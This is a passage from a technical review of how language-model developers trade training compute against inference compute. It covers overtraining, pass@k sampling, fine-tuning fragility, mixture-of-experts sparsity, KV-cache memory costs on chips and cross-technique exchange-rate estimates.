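| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% | 149M, 7 | 0.07% | 611M, 2 |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% | 84M, 12 | 5.8% | 901M, 1 |
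| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% | 37M, 27 | 18.4% | 901M, 1 |
| Commonsense causes | 8.1% | 37M, 27 | 1.4% | 901M, 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | 37M, 27 | 1.1% | 901M, 1 |

The overtrained model won every time, usually by a wide margin. At this training budget, the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The 901-million-parameter model was trained on about 5 per parameter, which makes it undertrained by the 20-to-1 rule. The 455-million-parameter model came closest to the rule, but it appears only in the LAMBADA row. "Chinchilla-optimal" here means the best choice in the experiment when sampling is ignored.

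Few released models were trained on anywhere near 3,100 tokens per parameter. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290, which is about 14 times the recommended 20. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives its ratio as about 290 times the recommended one.

### What the sampling result leaves out

Some of the scores look strangely low. ARC-Easy questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but no model in the table reached even 1%. This is because Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability that each model assigned to the exact text of the right answer, so a correct answer worded differently doesn't count. They didn't draw any samples or have the models choose an option.

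Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker, and the 27-to-1 advantage in samples helps much less without one. On LAMBADA, the checker would have to pick out the right last word from 27 guesses. Majority voting needs no checker, but its gains soon level off. A checker would also use compute that the inference budget doesn't include. If a 901-million-parameter model processed each of the 27 samples once, the checking alone would take about 24 times the whole budget.

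The largest model tested has fewer than a billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOPs of training, about 400,000 times the largest budget they tested, and assume an inference budget equal to the compute the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses for one answer. The two methods agree on the direction, which is some reassurance because they model different quantities. But both rest on the same loss formula and the same small models, and Sardana and colleagues found that this formula fits worst for small models trained for a very long time.

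The recommendation doesn't depend on the number of queries, because the training cap covers a whole run and the inference cap covers one token. A laboratory with ten users and a company with a billion would get the same recommendation. In the experiment with real models, total inference compute equals training compute once the service has produced about 13 billion tokens. A company that expected to produce far more would want to move some of its compute from inference to training.

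Volume can be put back by giving both uses a single budget, 6ND + 2NkQ, where Q is the number of tokens served before extra sampling. Minimising the first formula under this budget gives

α·A/N^α = (1 + kR/3)·β·B/D^β

with R equal to Q/D. This is Sardana and colleagues' equation with the inference load multiplied by the number of samples. A research group that asks a thousandth as many questions but takes a thousand samples of each should train the same size of model as a service that answers once, for the same amount of training text.

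The budget also determines k, the number of samples per query. For a given amount of training text, the best k falls as use grows, in proportion to R^(−1/(1 + γ)), because each extra sample must be drawn for more queries. The product kR rises, but more slowly than R, so heavier use still favours a smaller model, though less strongly than if k were fixed. Nobody has tested this combined version, and it still assumes a perfect checker.

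### Fine-tuning overtrained models

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, before they release it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pretraining can make this later training less effective. They fine-tuned several copies of the open model OLMo-1B, saved at different points in pretraining, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text were always better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

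To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models (15 to 90 million parameters) and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning had a similar effect when they held its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant. The benefit of more pretraining outweighs this growing fragility only up to some amount of text. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning postpone that point but can also limit how much the model learns from the new examples.

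The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the effect begins. If the ratio is what matters, Sardana and colleagues' 13.6-billion-parameter model is safe at about 330 tokens per parameter, but their 7.8-billion-parameter model for 100 trillion tokens of use, at about 2,100 tokens per parameter, is close to the range where the effect began in OLMo-1B.

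The amount of text may not be the cause of the damage from fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to lowering the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. This leaves the model in a sharper region, where a small change in the weights changes its predictions more. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training, the damage from fine-tuning rose abruptly when the rate began to fall.

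Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues' small models are also evidence against it as a full explanation, because the ones trained on more text were more fragile even though all of them finished with a learning rate of zero. However, a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of more text is hard to separate from the effect of low rates.

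The choice matters because learning rates are easier to change than the amount of training text. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate at which the model still learns the task. In tests on OLMo-1B, *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when fine-tuning shifted gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one, or kept mixing in some of the original text.

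Roberts and colleagues checked whether their result holds despite this problem. They fine-tuned their models on three of the tasks in two ways, with the models learning either from the whole text or from only the answers. They then compared the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one again. Each cell gives the overtrained model's pass@k first.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Whole text | Answers only |
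|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% and 0.30% | 2.8% and 0.45% | 2.6% and 0.38% |
| SciQ | 1.2% and 0.22% | 56.1% and 29.0% | 66.8% and 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% and 0.07% | 5.6% and 1.5% | 8.2% and 3.4% |

The overtrained models kept their lead, though on SciQ it shrank from more than fivefold to about a sixth. The best ratio of text to parameters moved somewhat closer to the Chinchilla rule but stayed well above it. Fine-tuning for a single exam is a much narrower test than turning a model into a general assistant, where Springer and colleagues saw the damage.

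### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts. The active parameters determine the FLOPs per token, but the inactive ones also help lower the loss. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), a formula based on active parameters alone fitted the measured losses poorly, with a score of 0.64 out of a perfect 1. Adding the number of experts and the number used per token raised the score to 0.98.

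A developer can therefore reduce inference compute by activating a smaller share of the model, without training for longer. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a loss formula to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed budget of training FLOPs, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest design in their range, which had 98.5% of its parameters inactive. They found an optimal level of sparsity only when they also accounted for how efficiently real chips could train each design.

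However, lower loss from inactive parameters doesn't always mean better answers. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always lowered the training loss and steadily improved scores on trivia and commonsense questions, but scores on GSM8K's math word problems improved only up to a point and then got worse. The best models on GSM8K had about 20 training tokens for each parameter, active or not, or about 6 billion parameters in total. Since the amount of text was fixed, this is evidence against adding too many experts, but not against training longer.

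Nakamura and colleagues found that, among models with equal training loss, those that activated more experts per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor more sampling at inference eliminated the difference. This undermines the assumption that two models with the same loss are equally good, which is central to Sardana and colleagues' method. A developer could choose the model with the least active compute at a given loss for trivia, but doing the same for mathematics would reduce accuracy.

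### Adding reinforcement learning to the budget

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and are rewarded for correct answers. This stage and pretraining share a compute budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the best way to divide compute between the two in chess, where the whole process takes little enough compute to repeat. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. They ran the reinforcement learning on four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting each from several amounts of pretraining.

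Within the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the share of puzzles solved by a roughly constant amount. A lower pretraining loss led to better results at the same amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining text increased the gain from each further increase in reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues combined these relations with a loss formula and searched for the best recipe at each total compute budget. In the best recipes, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget and the model grew, while the number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla rule.

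Shen and colleagues don't count the compute for using the model after training, so that last result doesn't contradict Sardana and colleagues. It does show that in chess, reinforcement learning alone gave no reason to overtrain, even though it involves a lot of sampling, which takes less compute with a smaller model.

Longer pretraining also did not make the next stage of training harder, although it had for Springer and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested this on mathematics with copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. The longer-trained copies improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. But even the longest-trained copy had only 200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B became harder to train in the next stage.

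Other papers study how to divide compute within reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares putting compute into model size, attempts, updates and the scoring of answers. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) assumes the pretrained model is already chosen. It recommends sampling more problems when there is compute for only a few training steps, and more attempts per problem as the number of steps grows. Neither paper counts the compute for serving the finished model.

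The value of reinforcement learning also depends on how a developer plans to use the model. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). For all but the smallest model, it barely improved pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and sometimes lowered it, because training strengthened some wrong moves along with the right ones. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more. Developers therefore have good reason to spend compute on reinforcement learning if their service shows users one unchecked answer, but may do better to put more of that compute into pretraining if it can generate 16 answers and test them all.

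## Measurements of hardware cost: why equal FLOPs can mislead

The exchange rates so far treat every floating-point operation as equally expensive. But a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Two systems with the same FLOPs per query can therefore occupy the same chips for very different lengths of time, and a company with a fixed stock of chips pays for that time whether or not the arithmetic units are busy.

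### How a chip generates text

A model's weights are stored in memory beside the chip's arithmetic units. To produce one token, the chip reads the weights and multiplies them by intermediate values. It also reads the KV cache, which holds results computed for every earlier token, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text. The cache grows with every token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 GB at four bits each, and the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them. The rack could do about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations in that time. Even if a token used every parameter, it would need only 2 × 10¹² operations, or 0.3% as many.

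Operators make better use of the arithmetic units by serving many users in one batch. The rack reads the weights once and applies them to everyone's next token. It can't share the caches, because each belongs to a different conversation. In Epoch AI's example, a conversation of 8,500 tokens has a cache of about 0.28 GB, so with 1,800 users the rack spends as long reading caches as reading weights. At 128,000 tokens per conversation, the two times are equal with only about 110 users.

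Batch size greatly affects how much hardware time each token takes. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites November 2026 results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which produced 804 tokens per second for five simultaneous requests and 48,929 for 1,536. Each token took about a sixtieth of the hardware time in the larger batch, but each user received only 32 tokens per second instead of 161.

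### Reading takes less time than writing

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic limits its speed. It has to write an answer one token at a time, so memory is usually the bottleneck. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack with 100 users needs about 100 milliseconds to read their 8,000-token prompts and about 920 milliseconds to write their 1,000-token answers. Each written token therefore takes about 73 times as long as a prompt token, although the 2N estimate gives both the same number of FLOPs. With 1,000 users, the ratio falls to 11.

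Serving software can narrow the gap by starting on new prompts while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. With this overlap, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users in Epoch AI's example. Beyond that point, each request occupies the rack for 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 9.2 milliseconds with 100 users. A model with few users can therefore need six times as much hardware per query as a popular one with the same FLOPs.

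Operators sometimes use extra FLOPs to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. This takes more FLOPs than ordinary decoding, but Epoch AI estimates that it triples the number of tokens generated per second at a given batch size.

Epoch AI also fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5. The chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also includes the effect of communication delays between chips. Memory is therefore probably a tighter limit than the specifications suggest.

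For AI agents, the 2N estimate can also count computation that the chips never perform. According to Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, coding agents routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of context, much of it unchanged from one step to the next. If the operator has kept the cache from earlier steps, the chips don't have to process the unchanged text again. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark built from long coding sessions, reports a cache hit rate above 95%. At that rate, the chips process about a twentieth of the input tokens.

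Whether the cache is still available depends on the storage around the chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA and Nebius in which a server without shared storage for caches spent 60% of its prompt processing on text it had already processed. Adding the storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold with the same model and chips. WEKA sells such storage, so the test may be a favourable case.

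### A cost model that includes memory

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, asked how the trade-off between model size and reasoning length changes when the count includes memory. For one answer of L tokens to a short question, their cost is

2NL + rDL² + I·DL²

The first term is the usual 2N FLOPs per token. The second is the arithmetic on the cache. D is the number of values the model adds to the cache with each token, and r is the number of attention heads that use each value.

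The third term is the time spent reading the cache, which averages L/2 tokens in length over the whole answer. Each value takes two bytes, so the chip reads an average of DL bytes per generated token and DL² bytes in total. Multiplying by I, the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte, converts the reading time into equivalent FLOPs. Sadhukhan and colleagues leave out the time to read the weights because a busy server spreads it over thousands of requests.

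This formula penalizes small models that reason for a long time, because the cache term grows with the square of the answer's length and D grows much more slowly than N. A 32,000-token cache takes 3.5 GB for the 0.6-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, nearly three times as much as the model's weights. The 32-billion-parameter model has 53 times as many parameters, but its cache at the same length takes 8 GB, only 2.3 times as much.

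The GB200 rack in Epoch AI's example can do about 1,250 four-bit operations per byte read, or roughly 300 at 16-bit precision. With I = 300, the last token of a 32,000-token answer takes the small model 1.2 billion operations on its parameters, plus a cache read that takes as long as a trillion operations. For the large model, the figures are 64 billion and 2.4 trillion. The large model's token therefore costs little more than twice as much, whereas the 2N estimate gives 53 times as much. For the price of one long answer from the large model, the small model can write an answer only about 1.5 times as long.

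The same formula shows how long an answer can be before the simple estimate becomes unreliable. The hardware cost of reading the cache exceeds that of the arithmetic on the parameters once an answer passes about 1,700 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model, or about 70 tokens for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### Larger models before longer reasoning

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2024. They capped the reasoning at various lengths and looked for the model and length that gave the highest accuracy at each budget. Every size was best at some budget when they counted only FLOPs, but once they included memory, the smallest model was best only where accuracy was negligible.

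Only the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models were worth running for more than 10,000 tokens. For the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models, a larger model became the better choice before the reasoning reached 5,000 tokens. Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore recommend increasing model size to about 14 billion parameters before lengthening the reasoning. Choosing this way cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three, compared with choosing by FLOPs. The 14-billion-parameter model also did best on AIME 2025 and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

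The threshold isn't fixed. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model was only 3% more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one, so there was little to gain from going larger, but a harder test could well raise the threshold. The advantage is also less clear at low accuracy. According to the appendix, the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models alternate in the lead until accuracy passes 40%.

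In a second family, the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model in that family has an unusually small cache, 1.75 GB for 32,000 tokens, while the 14-billion one needs 6 GB. Cache design thus matters as much as the number of parameters. Kimi K2.6 is a more extreme case. By Epoch AI's figures it stores about 35 kilobytes per token, a third as much as the smallest Qwen3 model, although it has more than 1,600 times the parameters. (Part of the difference comes from storing each value in one byte instead of two.)

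Sadhukhan and colleagues found the same 14-billion-parameter threshold for repeated sampling, with attempts that averaged 14,000 to 16,000 tokens and were capped at 32,768. They scored these runs by pass@k so that the quality of a verifier wouldn't affect the comparison. The results therefore assume a perfect verifier and leave out the compute that verification would require.

*Kinetics* compares finished models and ignores the compute used to train them, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute. But it suggests that the rates measured in FLOPs are too low for systems that reason at length. For example, the curves that Brown and colleagues fitted on MATH imply that four samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 match one from the 70-billion-parameter version, for less than half the FLOPs. In the Llama 3 family, doubling the parameters multiplies the cache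 size by only 1.27, so the larger model's cache would be about twice the size of the smaller one's. If answers were long enough for cache reads to dominate, the four small-model samples would take nearly twice as much hardware time as the single large-model sample. The solutions in that experiment were short, so the FLOP comparison was more accurate there.

*Kinetics* calculates hardware costs from the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip, not from timed runs. It also adds the time for arithmetic to the time for memory access, which assumes that the chip can't do both at once. When Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the larger of the two, the larger models did slightly better. They acknowledge that their conclusion may not hold on a personal computer. With one user, reading the weights can take most of the time, and a small model has fewer weights to read.

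### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention removes most of the penalty on small models. For each new token, the model reads only a fixed number of cache entries that seem relevant, instead of the whole cache. The total amount read then grows in proportion to the answer's length, not its square. With this change, the Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets. Models without sparse attention needed more than ten times the resources to reach the same accuracy.

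These gains are a best case because they come from a version of sparse attention that always finds the most relevant entries and uses no resources to do so. Sadhukhan and colleagues also chose the number of entries and samples separately for each problem, after seeing which setting worked. A practical version groups the cache into blocks, scores each block by an average of its entries, and reads only the blocks with the highest scores. It matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with about 8.6 times fewer resources. It also raised the smallest model's throughput on H200 chips by about 26 times, an estimate based on measurements of individual layers rather than a complete serving system.

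The 14-billion threshold applies to models with ordinary attention. Someone comparing a small model with a large one needs to know how each handles its cache, and most of the experiments on search and sampling don't report this.

Different chips can also relax the limit. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points to designs with memory built into the chip. Groq's LPU moves data at 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times as fast as a B200. But this kind of memory holds much less, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

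### Fast answers and cheap answers

Long reasoning also makes users wait. Wang and colleagues found that voting over parallel answers can be 1.6 times faster than generating one long chain, but this depends on the chip having spare arithmetic capacity. The single chain needed about a ninth as many tokens, but the chip produced them at a sixteenth of the rate. Going from one answer to 16 raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 10% and took almost no extra time, because all the answers shared each read of the weights. By 64 answers, further gains were slight and the growing caches had begun to slow the chip.

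This benefits someone with a machine to themselves. On a busy server, the extra samples take up batch slots that other users could have filled, so generating nine times the tokens may well cost more even though the answer arrives sooner. The comparison also depends on the length of each sample. Sixteen answers of 2,000 tokens and one chain of 32,000 take the same FLOPs by the 2N estimate, but the single chain needs 16 times as much cache reading.

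Splitting the model across more chips can shorten the wait, but speed rises much less than the number of chips. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* reports that four chips made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model only 1.7 times faster, so each token took about 2.4 times as much chip time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became slower, perhaps because of the time the chips spent coordinating.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, timed models that read both images and text on a single H100 chip. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL took 2.7 seconds to write 128 tokens, while the 2-billion-parameter version took 4.1 seconds to write 256. By the 2N estimate, the larger model used twice the compute, but it finished sooner because it wrote half as many tokens and its speed was only about a quarter lower, at 47 tokens per second against 62.

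These timings probably understate how much slower the larger model is. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models ran at almost the same speed, which suggests that a fixed delay at each step determined their speed. At 16-bit precision, the 8-billion-parameter model's weights take up about 16 GB, which an H100 can read in roughly 5 milliseconds, but each token took 21 milliseconds. Better-optimised software would probably widen the speed gap between the two models.

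Dong and colleagues also save time by having a large model read reasoning instead of writing it. When a small model and the large one give different short answers, the small one writes out its reasoning. If their answers still differ, the large model reads that reasoning and answers again. Reading takes the large model as many FLOPs as writing the same number of tokens, but far less time. In the paper's measurements, the 8-billion-parameter model took 115 milliseconds to process 1,536 tokens of image and text and produce its first token, less time than it took to write the next six.

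A verifier that reads a finished solution and returns a score processes it in one parallel pass, so it costs less to run than its FLOPs suggest. The correction to the results of Wu and colleagues, whose 34-billion-parameter verifier accounted for most of the small model's total FLOPs, is therefore smaller in hardware cost than in FLOPs. The verifiers that Singhi and colleagues tested don't get this saving because they write out their reasoning.

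### Active and total parameters

The chips running a mixture-of-experts model spend more time reading weights than its low FLOP count suggests. In a batch serving many users, the tokens together use nearly every expert, so the chips have to read nearly all the weights at each step. Epoch AI therefore counts all 500 GB of Kimi K2.6's weights, even though each token uses only a small share of them.

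Each GB200 chip has about 186 GB of memory, so Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model, needs at least three to run. A dense model with the same number of active parameters might fit on one. The difference shrinks with enough users, because each read of the weights serves more people, but a mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch to reach that point. A comparison that matches only active FLOPs therefore understates its hardware cost most when demand is low.

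Activating only some of a model's experts doesn't reduce the hardware demands of long reasoning either. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that recent designs cut the arithmetic on parameters by a factor of 10 to 20 but leave the work of attention unchanged. Cache reads then make up an even larger share of the total work.

### Measuring chips by what they can serve

FLOPs are a poor measure of both a query's cost and a chip's capacity to serve queries. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index as an alternative measure of chip capacity. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, as a multiple of what Nvidia's GB300 can serve.

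For agents, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 in the index, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Communication between chips accounts for part of this gap. The GB300, in racks that link 72 chips, has 1.9 times the capacity of the B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

If training speed follows arithmetic speed, a service running this kind of inference that took as much chip time as training its model on H100s would take a tenth as much as training on GB300s. The exchange rate stays the same, because reducing inference chip time by a constant factor doesn't change how many orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute. But the best way to divide a stock of chips shifts towards smaller or less-trained models that use more compute per query.

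The factor of 25 comes from a model of long agent sessions, which depend heavily on memory, so the gain is probably smaller for short chats. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, across all chips sold, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An estimate of the world's inference capacity based on FLOPs alone would have missed nearly half of that growth.

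### Training compute that goes uncounted

A small model that competes with a large one usually depends on training that the formula 6ND leaves out.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than the formula gives because it can involve several models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists four for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method: the model being trained, a reward model that scores its answers, a critic that predicts the score from a partial answer, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

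Suppose all four models have N parameters. Each token takes 2N FLOPs to generate, 2N for each of the other three models to process, and 6N for each of the two models that the training step updates. The total is 20N, more than three times the 6N of pretraining. A common alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. If a program also replaces the reward model by checking the answers, the total falls to 10N.

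Even these figures understate the hardware needed. Writing the answers takes only a tenth to a fifth of the FLOPs, but Besta and colleagues say it dominates the running time, because the model has to write one token at a time. They also cite OpenAI's report that it used ten times more reinforcement learning compute to develop its o3 model than before. The more reinforcement learning a developer does, the less useful 6ND is as a measure of what it took to train a reasoning model.

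Verifiers need training as well. Liu and colleagues used a verifier with 72 billion parameters to guide models with as few as 0.5 billion. If a 72-billion-parameter verifier and a 7-billion-parameter model were pretrained on the same amount of text, the verifier would require about ten times as much pretraining compute. A developer who already has a large model can turn it into a verifier with much less compute.

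FLOP counts for distilled models can leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Liu and colleagues put the pretraining of their distilled 7-billion-parameter model at about an eightieth of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, or 1 unit to R1's 80. If R1 was trained only to produce this student, the student's total is 81 units, slightly more than that of R1, the model it competes with. If R1's training is divided evenly among ten students, each student's total is 9 units. If R1 would have been trained anyway, the student's total is only its own unit plus the compute R1 used to write the training examples.

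Whether to count the teacher model's training compute depends on who is using the figure. A government estimating how much training compute a capability requires has to include it, even if the company that serves the student model doesn't.

### Checking a FLOP-matched comparison

A claim that a small model beats a large one at equal compute is worth more if it survives these checks:

- Did the large model get the same help? Snell and colleagues gave theirs a single greedy answer. A fair test also lets it sample, reason and use the verifier.
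- How long are the answers? For a few hundred tokens from a model with tens of billions of parameters, 2N per token is a reasonable estimate. For thousands of tokens, or a very small model, look for the size of the KV cache and the type of attention.
- Are input and output tokens counted separately, and had the system already cached the input?
- How many requests did the chips serve at once? Sampling that is nearly free for one user can be expensive on a full server.
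- If either model is a mixture of experts, how many parameters does it have in total, and how many chips does it need?
- What picked the final answer? If it was an answer key, the result is an upper limit. If it was a model, its size and running cost belong in the total.
- Where did the small model and its verifier get their skills? Add the reinforcement learning, and decide how much of any teacher's training to include.
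- What did each correct answer cost, in chip time or money? A falling price per token can hide the difference. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens faster than tokens got cheaper.

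## Estimates that compare several techniques

Each experiment so far measured one or two ways of trading training compute against inference compute, on its own models and tasks. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared five on a common scale: overtraining, tree search, pruning, repeated sampling and chain of thought. They used published results on how performance depends on compute to work out which combinations of training and inference compute perform equally well. Their Epoch AI report is still the usual source for a general exchange rate, and Epoch AI's argument for spending about equally on training and inference relies on it.

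### Calculating a span

For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson drew equal-performance curves and marked the span where trading between training and inference compute was reasonably efficient. The span ends where saving a little of one kind of compute starts to take more than six times as much of the other, measured in orders of magnitude. At exactly 6 to 1, halving one means multiplying the other by 64.

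Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, with its published constants, reproduces the spans that Villalobos and Atkinson report for overtraining. A model slightly smaller than the one that reaches a given loss with the least training compute needs almost no extra training to match that loss, so the first small increase in training compute replaces a lot of inference compute. The exchange becomes less favorable as the model shrinks. When the model is about 79% of its original size, a 1% increase in training compute reduces inference compute by about 6%. At about 15%, further reductions in size need so much more text that training compute must rise by about 6% to reduce inference compute by 1%. Between those two sizes, training compute rises by 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16, and inference compute falls by 0.7, a factor of 5.

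Dividing 0.7 by 1.2 gives an average exchange rate of about 0.6, but the rate falls along the curve, from 6 at the start of the span to 1.6 at half the original size, about 0.5 at a quarter and one-sixth at the end. A developer considering whether to shrink a model needs the rate at that model's size, because the average could be wrong by a factor of ten at the start of the span.

The length of a span also depends on the cut-off, which is a matter of judgement. With a cut-off of 2 to 1, the same formula gives spans of only about 0.4 for training and 0.3 for inference. With the original cut-off and the constants from the replication of Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, it gives about 1.0 for training and 0.6 for inference.

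Villalobos and Atkinson also give the example of matching Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute and a hundred times the training compute. Under the formula, the increase in training compute depends on the starting point. A tenfold reduction in inference compute from Chinchilla itself, which is more than twice too large according to the published constants, takes about three times the training compute. The same reduction from the best model with the same loss takes tens of thousands of times as much.

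### Spans and average rates

Epoch AI reproduces the spans for all the techniques. Pruning, the only technique not introduced earlier, removes the least useful parameters from a trained model, usually with some further training to recover lost performance. The table lists repeated sampling twice because its value depends on how easy the answers are to check. Each exchange rate is the inference span divided by the training span.

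| Technique | Training span (orders of magnitude) | Inference span (orders of magnitude) | Average exchange rate | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Span falls suddenly toward zero near perfect performance |
| Pruning | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Span grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 | Span grows |
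| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | None |
| Chain of thought | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown |

Average rates are not a good way to rank the techniques. Repeated sampling can replace a thousandfold increase in training compute when checking answers takes little compute, but only a tenfold increase when checking takes a lot. Yet the first case has the highest, and so least favorable, average rate of any technique, partly because its range extends far into diminishing returns. An operator can stop sooner and get a better rate.

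For tree search, the average of 1 is close to the 1.2 that Jones measured in Hex, where the trade-off also ended once play was perfect.

The other effects of scale are less certain. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the inference span for pruning by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, and lengthens both spans for sampling by 0.75 orders of magnitude when outputs are easy to check. They advise scepticism about such trends when they are extrapolated over many orders of magnitude.

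### AlphaCode and the price of checking

The evidence on sampling came from AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system that solves programming-contest problems. It generates thousands of candidate programs or more, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that AlphaCode would need a tenth of the training compute if it used about 30 times as much inference compute (1.5 orders of magnitude more).

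Another AlphaCode comparison is more favourable to sampling. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) notes that the 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem beat the 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train and about 31 times as much per sample. The smaller model therefore used about 33 times as much inference compute per problem. So 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced two of training compute. That is at most 0.75 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, because the smaller model beat the larger one rather than just matching it.

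One pair of models isn't enough to determine which figure is right, and AlphaCode is an old system. The curves that Brown and colleagues fitted to Llama 3's results on contest problems imply a rate of about 0.8. But those curves are based on a perfect checker, whereas AlphaCode had to choose ten programs to submit.

The estimate for easily checked answers applies where a computer can test every attempt and failures do no harm, as with formal proofs. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to qualify, and named hacking and chip design as possible examples. The far end of this span, with a thousandth of the training compute and a million times the inference compute, is also impractical for a service with many users. Training a system with a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs,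 so an answer that used a million times as much would take 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about as much as the smaller system's whole training run.

A later paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examines programming benchmarks whose tests miss some errors. The missed errors cap accuracy no matter how much compute is used, and the cap was lower for weaker models because more of their passing programs were wrong. A sufficiently weak model therefore can't match a strong model's single attempt, however many samples it draws. Among tasks whose answers are easy to check, the spans of 3 and 6 are best reserved for those with proof checkers or tests that catch nearly every error.

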